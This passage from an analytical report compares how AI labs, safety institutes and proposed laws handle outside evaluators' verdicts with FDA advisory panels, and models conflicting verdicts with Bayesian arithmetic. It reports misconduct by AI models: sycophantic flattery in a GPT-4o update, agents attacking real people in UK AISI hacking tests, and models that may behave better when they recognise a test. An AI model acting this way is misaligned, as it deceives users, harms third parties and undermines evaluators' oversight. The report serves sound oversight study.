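Anthropic therefore did not overrule Apollo in the ordinary sense, because its internal testers agreed with Apollo about the early version and the company did not release it. Customers needed to know whether later training had fixed the problem, and only Anthropic's own assessors answered that question. The company did not report any repeat of Apollo's tests on the released model.

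The FDA did something similar with elamipretide when it reconsidered the drug on a new basis without going back to the panel. Repeating the evaluation would have been much easier for Apollo, which already had its test scenarios and needed only access to the new version. The results could have gone either way, but if the released model had passed easily, Anthropic would have had better support for its decision than its own assurances.

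Anthropic still deserves some credit for openness. It published embarrassing advice, explained why it went ahead, and let readers see how much depended on its own tests.

### The recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. A company can't recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst case before release by training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of danger in its safety policy.

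OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and an academic expert to review this method. They saw a draft paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They reviewed how OpenAI had measured the danger, but the release remained OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI adopted 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. It adopted nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent and two of the ten less urgent ones. The urgent recommendations it adopted included adding training data on laboratory problem-solving and updating a virology test.

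| Reviewers' rating | Recommendations | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly urgent | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Less urgent | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 22 | 11 | 50% |

The 50% figure understates how responsive OpenAI was, because the company concentrated on what reviewers thought most important. But the count, like the FDA's rate of agreement with its panels, weights every item equally, even though one rejected recommendation could matter more than nine accepted clarifications.

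OpenAI published the three urgent recommendations it turned down, along with its reasons. The reviewers wanted it to give the model stronger support during all the tests, such as several attempts at each problem, but OpenAI expected little gain from rerunning everything. They wanted it to drop a biology test that they thought could give false reassurance, and OpenAI replied that the test was imperfect but gave information that no other test did. They wanted comparisons with closed models as well as open ones, but OpenAI thought the added danger from an open release depends on what other open models can already do.

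The third answer is reasonable if the question is how much a bad actor gains from this release. The first answer is weaker, because a worst-case estimate is meant to show what happens when someone tries everything, and people who download the model can keep trying for years.

METR published its own summary of the review on October 23, 2025, eleven weeks after the release. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's account of what the reviewers had recommended, whereas readers of an FDA briefing document get both sides before the decision.

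### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. The model praised bad ideas, reinforced users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said the following week that the update had done well in its standard tests and that the small share of users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

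These testers helped OpenAI check new models before release, so their misgivings resemble those of dissenting FDA staff more than those of an advisory panel. No independent body reviewed the update.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery, so the model's good results were no evidence against what the testers had noticed. The user trial was arguably misleading, because people tend to enjoy being flattered and an overly agreeable model would score well because of that fault. The trial's good results then helped the model pass the final check. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

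This case doesn't show that a company should stop a release whenever a tester is uneasy. Testers may well have wrongly felt that other updates were slightly off, and OpenAI hasn't published a record of such cases. The public heard about these misgivings only because the release failed. A list of every reservation and its outcome would let researchers estimate how often testers' hunches are right, much as Eadie and colleagues tried to do for disputed drugs.

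OpenAI promised to give such judgements more weight and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics are good. It could correct this mistake because the model ran on its own servers, and the full rollback took about a day. The FDA spent years trying to undo its clearance of Menaflex and lost in court. Nobody could undo the release of gpt-oss, because its weights were public.

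## What AI safety institutes can do with a verdict

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update voluntarily. If a government institute had reached the same verdict first, in most countries it would have had to persuade the company to withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test models and publish their findings, but they cannot stop a release. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026. Its panel of outside scientists is the closest match in AI to an FDA advisory committee.

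### What the UK and US institutes can do

UK AISI relies on developers for access before release. It tested three Anthropic models for signs of misalignment, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, under what it calls an "ongoing collaboration". Early access is valuable because the company can still retrain the model, but a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it. In September 2026 a committee of MPs planned to ask four leading developers whether pre-release testing should be "legally mandatory", according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

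The institute does publish unwelcome findings. In August 2026 it reported serious misbehaviour by an Anthropic model a week after discovering it and before the company had finished its own analysis.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed the institute and changed its mission without needing approval from Congress. DLA Piper (2026) reported on a draft bill from June 2026 that would put CAISI into law. The bill would make the institute harder to abolish, but the secretary would still appoint its director.

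### The EU AI Office's powers

Developers do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model in the EU, so the Office needs a reason to act against one. The FDA was in a similar position after it cleared Menaflex, but the Commission has better tools. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

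Under a regulation in force since August 10, the Commission can demand at least the access that a company's own employees have to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging it could use to watch the evaluators. This is a sensible precaution, since a company that could see the tests could train its next model to pass them.

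In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it shows a risk of serious harm and makes a preliminary finding that the company has broken the AI Act. A verdict that a model is dangerous is therefore not enough. A serious risk will often coincide with a breach, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. But the Office would have to argue that the company had handled the danger badly, which is harder to establish than the danger itself.

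So far the public enforcement steps have mostly been requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

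Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Office would have little power over a model during the period when an unfavorable verdict could help most. The Office could reply that these incidents are evidence of how well the companies control models they already sell. That argument seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it in court.

A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be a big undertaking for a small office. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

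### Who sits on the EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed all 60 on June 1, 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. No country can have more than three members, and at least four fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which share the EU's single market. According to the European Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and most of them work in universities.

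Members cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Several voters on the FDA's peptide panel would probably have had trouble meeting an equivalent rule. But the Commission's rule applies to the individual member. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic. Excluding people like him would make the panel less informed, just as excluding the doctors who treat a rare disease would make a panel on that disease less informed.

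The rules for experts who evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf go somewhat further. To judge their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous twelve months. It can appoint panel members directly as evaluators, so the same person may both advise on a case and test the model.

The panel's separation from the AI Office is less clear. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In November, the Commission's list of panel members still included someone of that name, apparently the same person. One vote in 60 hardly matters, but the reason for keeping FDA employees from voting on drug panels applies here too.

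### What happens when the panel raises an alert

The FDA decides when its panels meet and what they vote on, but the EU panel can start a case itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. That category brings stricter duties, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations belongs in it.

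"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, much lower than the "substantial evidence" the FDA asked its panel about for deramiocel. An alert has to describe the facts and give reasons, but the panel does not have to prove the model is unsafe.

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of all panel members, which is 31 of 60, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 35 members voted and 28 supported an alert, it would fail despite support from 80% of voters. The panel's rules of procedure may soften this by providing for a "silence procedure", in which silence usually counts as consent.

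Getting evidence is also difficult. If the panel member leading a task wants documents from a developer, a third of the members (20) must first authorise the request. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Only the lead member and the two colleagues assigned to the task may see the documents. If they used them to support an alert, most of the 31 members voting for it would have to rely on three people's description of the evidence. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic are in a similar position.

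Once the Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. It can pause this deadline by asking for more details. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and panel members then advise on the measures. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The regulation requires the Office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but not to explain why it closed an alert, which is a far more important decision. The EPA, by contrast, must give its clean air committee reasons when it departs from the committee's advice.

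The public might never learn of a closed alert. The regulation's list of what the Commission must publish about the panel includes members' declarations and the panel's opinions, but not alerts. An alert is arguably a kind of opinion, since alerting the Office is among the panel's tasks under Article 68. Even then, the Commission could withhold it to protect trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests, and panel members may not disclose confidential information.

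No alert from the panel has become public, but it is hard to be sure whether the panel has ever issued one. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year, until its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months nobody could send an alert.

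The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 25, does not mention any alert either. It reports that the panel had contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Since the Office was already investigating, the panel had less reason to raise an alert. But contributing questions is not the same as giving a separate verdict, and outsiders cannot tell from the requests whether the panel and the Office agree.

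### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 test

The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 produced a finding that can be compared with the developer's account of the same events. The institute ran its hacking exercises 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the institute's report, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Willison (2026) noted that the attempts failed and that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

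If the 43 runs that Anthropic assessed are the Mythos 5 runs among the institute's 122, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of them (21%) and the other models in one of 79. The numbers are small, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Anthropic could not have made this comparison from its own runs, because the comparison requires someone who tests several companies' models under the same conditions.

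In August the two organisations said little about why the model had behaved this way. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The institute asked for its findings to be read with "caution and nuance", according to The Record. Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), stressed the missing safeguards and the deliberate internet access. Both points are true, but they draw attention from the model to the test.

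By October both the institute and Anthropic had moved towards blaming the model. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model, asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic's October assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

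The replay weakens the most charitable explanation, that the model thought everything was fictional, because telling it otherwise should then have made a difference. The explanation is still possible, since a model that suspects a test may think the warning is part of the test.

The institute had run a test that ended up targeting strangers, so it had an interest in finding the model at fault. Anthropic had the opposite interest. Its harsh description of its own model is therefore better evidence than the same description from the institute would have been, and their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two organisations with the same stake.

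The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the situation as a test. The models may be better behaved, or they may just be better at recognising a test. METR and Anthropic face much the same uncertainty in their disagreement about how many misaligned models Anthropic's tests would catch.

The institute said that the test conditions did not reflect commercial use, but they are closer to normal use for some customers, so the test matters more for them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the safety classifiers built into the generally available Claude Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

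No release decision depended on either account, because selected customers already had the model. Anthropic also didn't have to answer the institute. It answered in some detail two months later, but a less open company could have said nothing more after its August statement.

The institute is also adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests, and it searched about 40,000 past test transcripts for similar behaviour.

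### The auditors that six companies have promised

In the United States, the next outside reviewers will be auditors. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

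On paper, this resembles the FDA's arrangement. The internal team does the work of the FDA's staff, the auditor is the outside adviser, and an executive decides. But the company employs the internal team, pays the auditor and appoints the executive. Auditors of company accounts have a similar conflict, and the law deals with it by setting accounting standards and making auditors liable for bad work. Without comparable rules, a company that disliked an auditor's verdict could hire a more agreeable one the following year.

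The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for setting minimum standards for internal controls. The delay is not serious if the standards turn out to be demanding, but weak standards would let an auditor truthfully report that a company had met them while its models remained risky.

### The three bills in Congress

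Three proposals would move the final decision from the company to the government. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law as of December 4. They differ mainly in who would judge a model and when.

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. That version would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also let the secretary suspend a model's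 development or deployment in some circumstances, and it would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would not override stronger state laws, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. Supporters of the July version, such as Andrew Freedman of the group Fathom, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules would go out of date and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better. He has a point about rules going out of date, but without a common standard, two auditors can reach opposite verdicts because they measure different things, and a regulator would have trouble telling this from a real disagreement about a model.

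The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is closest to drug regulation, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The company would then bear the burden of proof, and ambiguous evidence would be a reason to wait. This would lead to more false alarms and slower releases. The FDA's basic review period of 180 days would be too slow for a field where new models can appear within months of each other, so a regulator would need much faster reviews, which would leave less time to hear from dissenters.

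The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with the legal authority that METR's team at Anthropic lacks. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could give evaluators' warnings some force even if the regulator ignored them, because plaintiffs would probably cite those warnings in court if the developer had released the model anyway. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if it passed in January 2027.

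Under all three, developers would answer to the regulator, but it is much less clear whether the regulator would have to respond to its evaluators or auditors when it rejected their advice. The EU's existing rules favour developers on this point. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and, on request, access to the file, except for the panel's internal documents. The panel gets no explanation if the Office closes an alert the panel raised.

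| Body or proposal | Reviewer | Adviser | Decider | Duty to give reasons | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Institute's scientists | The institute, to the developer | Developer | None | Institute publishes reports |
| CAISI | CAISI's scientists | CAISI, to the developer | Developer | None | At CAISI's discretion |
| EU AI Office | Office staff and outside evaluators | Scientific panel | European Commission | To the panel for refused information requests, but not for closed alerts | Panel opinions, with exceptions; alerts not listed |
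| Auditors promised by six companies | Company's safety team | Auditor that the company hires | Company | None in law | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Regulator's evaluators | Independent auditors, in the July version | Commerce Department regulator | Depends on final text | Developers' transparency reports, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act (not law) | Regulator's evaluators | Depends on final text | Commerce Department regulator, before release | Depends on final text | Depends on final text |
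| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Depends on final text | Commerce Department regulator | Depends on final text | Depends on final text |

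## How to weigh two conflicting verdicts

A company executive or government regulator deciding whether to release an AI model may receive one report that it is safe and another that it is unsafe. Siding with the better experts is a reasonable start, but the right choice also depends on whether the two groups tend to make the same mistakes and how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. A worked example with invented numbers shows how much these factors matter.

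### What each pair of verdicts implies

Suppose that 10% of the models that reach this stage are unsafe. The staff object to 80% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones, while the panel objects to 70% of the unsafe models and 20% of the safe ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the panel is no more likely to misjudge a model that the staff have misjudged.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe. The staff object to 80 of these, and the panel objects to 70% of those 80, or 56. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

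| Who objects | Unsafe models | Safe models | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 18 | 76% |
| Only the staff | 24 | 72 | 25% |
| Only the panel | 14 | 162 | 8% |
| Neither | 6 | 648 | 1% |

The last column is Bayes' rule, which here just means dividing the unsafe models in a row by all the models in it. It is often easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after both verdicts} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{LR}_{\text{staff}} \times \text{LR}_{\text{panel}}$$

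A verdict's likelihood ratio is how often a group gives it on unsafe models divided by how often the group gives it on safe ones. A staff objection has a ratio of 80/10, or 8, and a panel objection has a ratio of 70/20, or 3.5. No objection has a ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22, from the staff and 30/80, or 0.375, from the panel. The prior odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 9, so when only the staff object, the odds become 1/9 × 8 × 0.375 = 1/3, which is a 25% chance that the model is unsafe.

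When only the panel objects, the chance of danger is 8%, slightly lower than the 10% before anyone examined the model. The staff's clearance lowers the odds a bit more than the panel's objection raises them. The objection still matters, because the chance would be only 1% if both groups had cleared the model.

### How much risk to accept

Let a needless delay cost 1 unit and a wrongful release cost $L$ units. If the chance that a model is unsafe is $p$, releasing it costs $pL$ on average and holding it back costs $1-p$. Releasing is the better choice when $pL < 1-p$, or

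$$p < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If a wrongful release is 5 times as bad as a needless delay, the official should release a model only when the chance of danger is below 17%. If it is 20 times as bad, the limit is 4.8%.

| Who objects | Chance of danger | Decision if $L = 5$ | Decision if $L = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | Hold | Hold |
| Only the staff | 25% | Hold | Hold |
| Only the panel | 8% | Release | Hold |
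| Neither | 1% | Release | Release |

At $L = 5$, the official should follow the staff's recommendation regardless of the panel's verdict. At $L = 20$, the official should stop the release if either group objects. So if only the panel objects to a model, two officials who agree on all the facts but use different values of $L$ could make opposite decisions.

The panel's verdict can change the decision in two ranges of $L$. If $L$ is between about 0.3 and 3, the official should release a model that the panel clears, even if the staff object. If $L$ is between about 12 and 108, the official should hold back a model that the panel objects to, even if the staff clear it. Above 108, the official should hold the model even when both groups clear it, because the remaining 1% risk is too high. For a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, $L$ could well be that large. The official would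 then need more accurate tests, since no combination of these two verdicts could justify a release.

$L$ also depends on who is choosing. A developer bears most of the loss from a delay but may bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model, so its $L$ tends to be lower than the public's.

### Letting one or both groups block a release

Many organisations use a fixed rule instead of calculating. Under one rule, an objection from either group blocks the release. Under another, only a joint objection does. The costs below are per 1,000 models, in units of one needless delay:

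| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models held | Cost if $L = 5$ | Cost if $L = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group can block | 6% | 28% | 282 | 372 |
| Staff decide alone | 20% | 10% | 190 | 490 |
| Both must object | 44% | 2% | 238 | 898 |

If either group can block a model, an unsafe one passes only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. But this rule also blocks 28% of safe models, because a false alarm from either group is enough. If the staff and panel must both object, they block only 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of unsafe models and let the other 44% through. At $L = 20$, this second rule's total loss is almost as large as the 900 from refusing every model.

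An official who consults a panel only after the staff have objected, and then follows the panel, in effect requires both to object. Schultz came close to this with the vagus nerve stimulator and Menaflex. In the example, this more than doubles the misses, from 20% to 44%, but reduces false alarms. Consulting the panel only about models that the staff have cleared would cut misses to 6% but increase false alarms. The timing of the consultation can therefore matter as much as the panel's accuracy.

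### When the panel copies the staff

The two groups rarely err independently, because the panel usually learns about a product partly from the staff. Suppose the panel adopts the staff's verdict half the time and otherwise judges for itself with the same accuracy as before.

| Who objects | Models per 1,000, independent | Chance of danger | Models per 1,000, half copied | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
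| Both | 74 | 76% | 122 | 56% |
| Only the staff | 96 | 25% | 48 | 25% |
| Only the panel | 176 | 8% | 88 | 8% |
| Neither | 654 | 0.9% | 742 | 1.8% |

Agreement between the staff and the panel is weaker evidence of safety when the panel sometimes copies the staff's verdict. The staff's clearance alone would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 2.4%. If an independent panel also clears the model, the chance falls to 0.9%, but if the panel copies the staff half the time, it falls only to 1.8%.

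A disagreement keeps its full weight even if the panel copies the internal reviewers' verdict on half the models, because the panel can only disagree about models it judged for itself. Copying halves the number of disagreements over both safe and unsafe models, so the proportion of disputed models that are unsafe stays the same.

Copying also makes the panel look better, because the staff it copies are more accurate. It catches 75% of unsafe models instead of 70%, and its false alarms fall from 20% to 15%. A regulator that rated its panels by accuracy, or by how often its decisions matched their votes, would prefer the panel that copies. Yet if either group can block a release, the share of unsafe models that both groups miss rises from 6% to 13%, because the panel catches fewer of those the staff miss.

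A panel's agreement with staff reviewers should count for less when its members have seen only the staff's briefing document, and disagreement in that case deserves close attention. FDA panels can usually check the staff's account against the company's own document, but not when the agency and the company write a joint one. Richard Pazdur, who then ran the FDA's cancer centre, wanted joint documents to be standard for cancer panels, according to Citeline's *Point-Counterpoint*. Caleb Alexander, a former member of the panel that reviewed aducanumab, called this risky and cited that drug.

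In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) scored the FDA reviewers' view on each question as unfavourable, neutral or favourable, which the main concordance studies did not do. After adjusting for the type of question and other factors, they found that panel members were about 33 percentage points more likely to vote yes when the reviewers were favourable than when they were unfavourable. Both groups saw the same trials, so this difference doesn't show how much the members copied the reviewers.

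Even if the staff and panel judge independently, both may miss a danger because the evidence they receive doesn't reveal it. Suppose the evidence hides the danger in 10 of the 100 unsafe models, and the staff still catch 80 in total and the panel 70. The chance of danger when neither objects rises to about 1.9%, much as it did with copying. But the chance of danger falls from 25% to 20% when only the staff object, and from 8% to 4.6% when only the panel objects, which is just low enough to justify a release at $L = 20$. So a lone objection keeps its full weight only if copying is the sole reason for the correlation.

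Evaluators who use similar tests would share this kind of blind spot if an AI model recognised the tests.

Asking questions may help panels learn what the documents leave out. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) used transcripts of FDA panels from 2007 to 2020 to model how members learn from the staff's and company's answers. In its simulations, cutting discussion time generally made recommendations much less accurate. This result depends on the model, but it supports giving a panel time to question both sides instead of relying on written material.

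### How the order of voting changes a panel's verdict

Panel members can also copy each other. Until 2007, members of FDA panels voted aloud in turn, often explaining their votes. In 1999 the chair of a panel on the painkiller Vioxx asked a member named Katona to start the voting, and Katona admitted having hoped not to go first on such a difficult question.

On August 1, 2007, the FDA switched its advisory committees to simultaneous voting. Members now press buttons at the same time, then announce and explain their votes. The FDA worried that voting in turn could compromise the result, but it rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public to know what each expert thought.

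Newham and Midjord used this change to estimate herding, where members vote against their own reading of the evidence because of earlier votes. Their data covered 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under the old system and 29% under the new one.

Fewer unanimous votes could have other causes, so Newham and Midjord built a model in which each member receives a private signal about the right answer, and some members also take earlier votes into account. They estimated that about half of the members were willing to be swayed by earlier votes, and that about 9% of votes cast one after another were herd votes. Temporary members were more willing to be swayed than regular ones (55% compared with 38%), and patient representatives were the least willing (32%).

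Even a herd vote rate of 9% can make a panel look much more certain than it is. In one simulation in Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, where yes and no were equally likely to be right beforehand, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25%. Officials pay attention to unanimity. The paper reports that the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations but 81.8% of majority ones.

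Chan and Markou think herding only partly explains why unanimous votes became less common after the switch to simultaneous voting. They argue that members who can't see their colleagues' votes before casting their own have more reason to question those colleagues beforehand. They studied 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and measured how varied each discussion was by how widely its words differed in meaning. After the switch, discussions became more varied, members put more of their questions to each other, and they shared speaking time more equally. They attribute just over half of the drop in unanimous votes to these richer discussions.

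Once the discussion was accounted for, the remaining effect of the voting rule was no longer statistically significant. But it was still almost half of the total effect, and the estimate was imprecise, so herding could explain it. Discussion and herding could both have influenced the votes.

Panels may also have become more accurate. Before the change, 6 of the 70 drugs (8.6%) that a panel recommended and the FDA approved later left the market over safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) after it. Of the drugs approved without a boxed warning, 14 of the 43 approved before the change later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 approved after it. Panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after, so they had not simply become stricter.

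This evidence is encouraging but not strong. Eleven withdrawals are too few to separate a real improvement from luck, and drugs reviewed earlier had more time for problems to surface. When Chan and Markou adjusted for time on the market, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant. Every panel switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and limits on members with conflicts of interest tightened at about the same time. The FDA also writes the warnings itself, so its staff may deserve some of the credit.

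Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of who speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined divided votes on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members seated so that they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings with simultaneous voting. Simple herding would predict the opposite, so the pattern may reflect how early speakers shape the discussion.

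The size of the panel can cause a different problem. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, a theoretical paper that uses FDA panels as its example, considers members who want both the panel's decision and their own vote to be right. A single vote rarely decides the outcome in a large panel, so members may vote to avoid being personally wrong. Simultaneous voting would not fix this, since the public still learns how everyone voted.

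### Financial ties and votes

Financial interests can also make a vote less informative. Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by FDA drug panel members from 1997 to 2011 in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014). Members with ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members without ties. For those who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If members without ties voted yes 60% of the time, these two groups would vote yes about 69% and 88% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none.

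Suppose that a single member in the example has the panel's accuracy, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for an objection and 0.375 for a clearance. A leaning of this kind, which multiplies the odds of a favourable vote by 4.97, changes these ratios to about 6.7 and 0.71. A company adviser's vote against the company is therefore unusually strong evidence, while the same adviser's vote in favour is rather weak evidence.

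Cooper and Golec, in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that committee members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts, but less likely to under a broader measure. Ties to competitors might explain some of this difference. In January 2025, for instance, the FDA let a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms take part in a meeting on an injection for herniated discs, according to GAO.

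Cooper and Golec found that expertise mattered more than conflicts. In an earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, they reported that average expertise fell sharply when Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. Whether that loss outweighs the reduction in bias depends on error rates, which are rarely known.

Conflicts of interest seldom change the outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* describes a study of 221 meetings in which excluding members with ties would not have changed any outcome. Conflicts matter more when votes are close. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a review of cancer immunotherapies in which members with conflict waivers voted to keep uses on the market more than three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds for other members. One of the six outcomes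 would have been different without the votes of members with waivers.

Patient and consumer representatives can have indirect ties that the FDA examines less closely. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked at 234 drug panel meetings from 2013 to 2022 in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the company seeking approval had donated to such a group. They did not test whether these ties affected votes.

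### Why the numbers are hard to get

An official using this method would struggle to fill in the first line of the example. A drug the FDA refuses usually never reaches the market, so nobody learns whether the refusal was a false alarm. Withdrawals and new warnings reveal some of the misses, but only after years of use.

Researchers can estimate error rates with a statistical model, but the estimates depend on the model's assumptions. Canen and Iaryczower estimated that seven of 15 FDA committees would make the right recommendation more than 80% of the time and that four would do so less than half the time. Those four were very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poor at the other. Canen and Iaryczower attribute this almost entirely to how members weighed approving a bad product against rejecting a good one, rather than to poor information.

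Newham and Midjord estimated that a member's own reading of the evidence is wrong about 20% of the time. If 13 such members erred independently, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time, which is hard to believe of a real panel. Their model infers accuracy largely from how often members agree, so it would also rate a panel as accurate if its members had all read the same misleading document.

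Without good error rates, the most useful check is whether the decision stays the same under reasonable changes to the numbers. At $L = 5$, the official should release a model to which only the panel objects, because its 8% risk is below the 17% limit. The risk would still be below the limit, at 15%, if the panel's false alarm rate were 10% instead of 20%, or at 16% if the share of unsafe models were 20% instead of 10%. If both were true, the risk would be 28%, and the official should hold the model. The case for release is therefore weaker than it looked from the first calculation.

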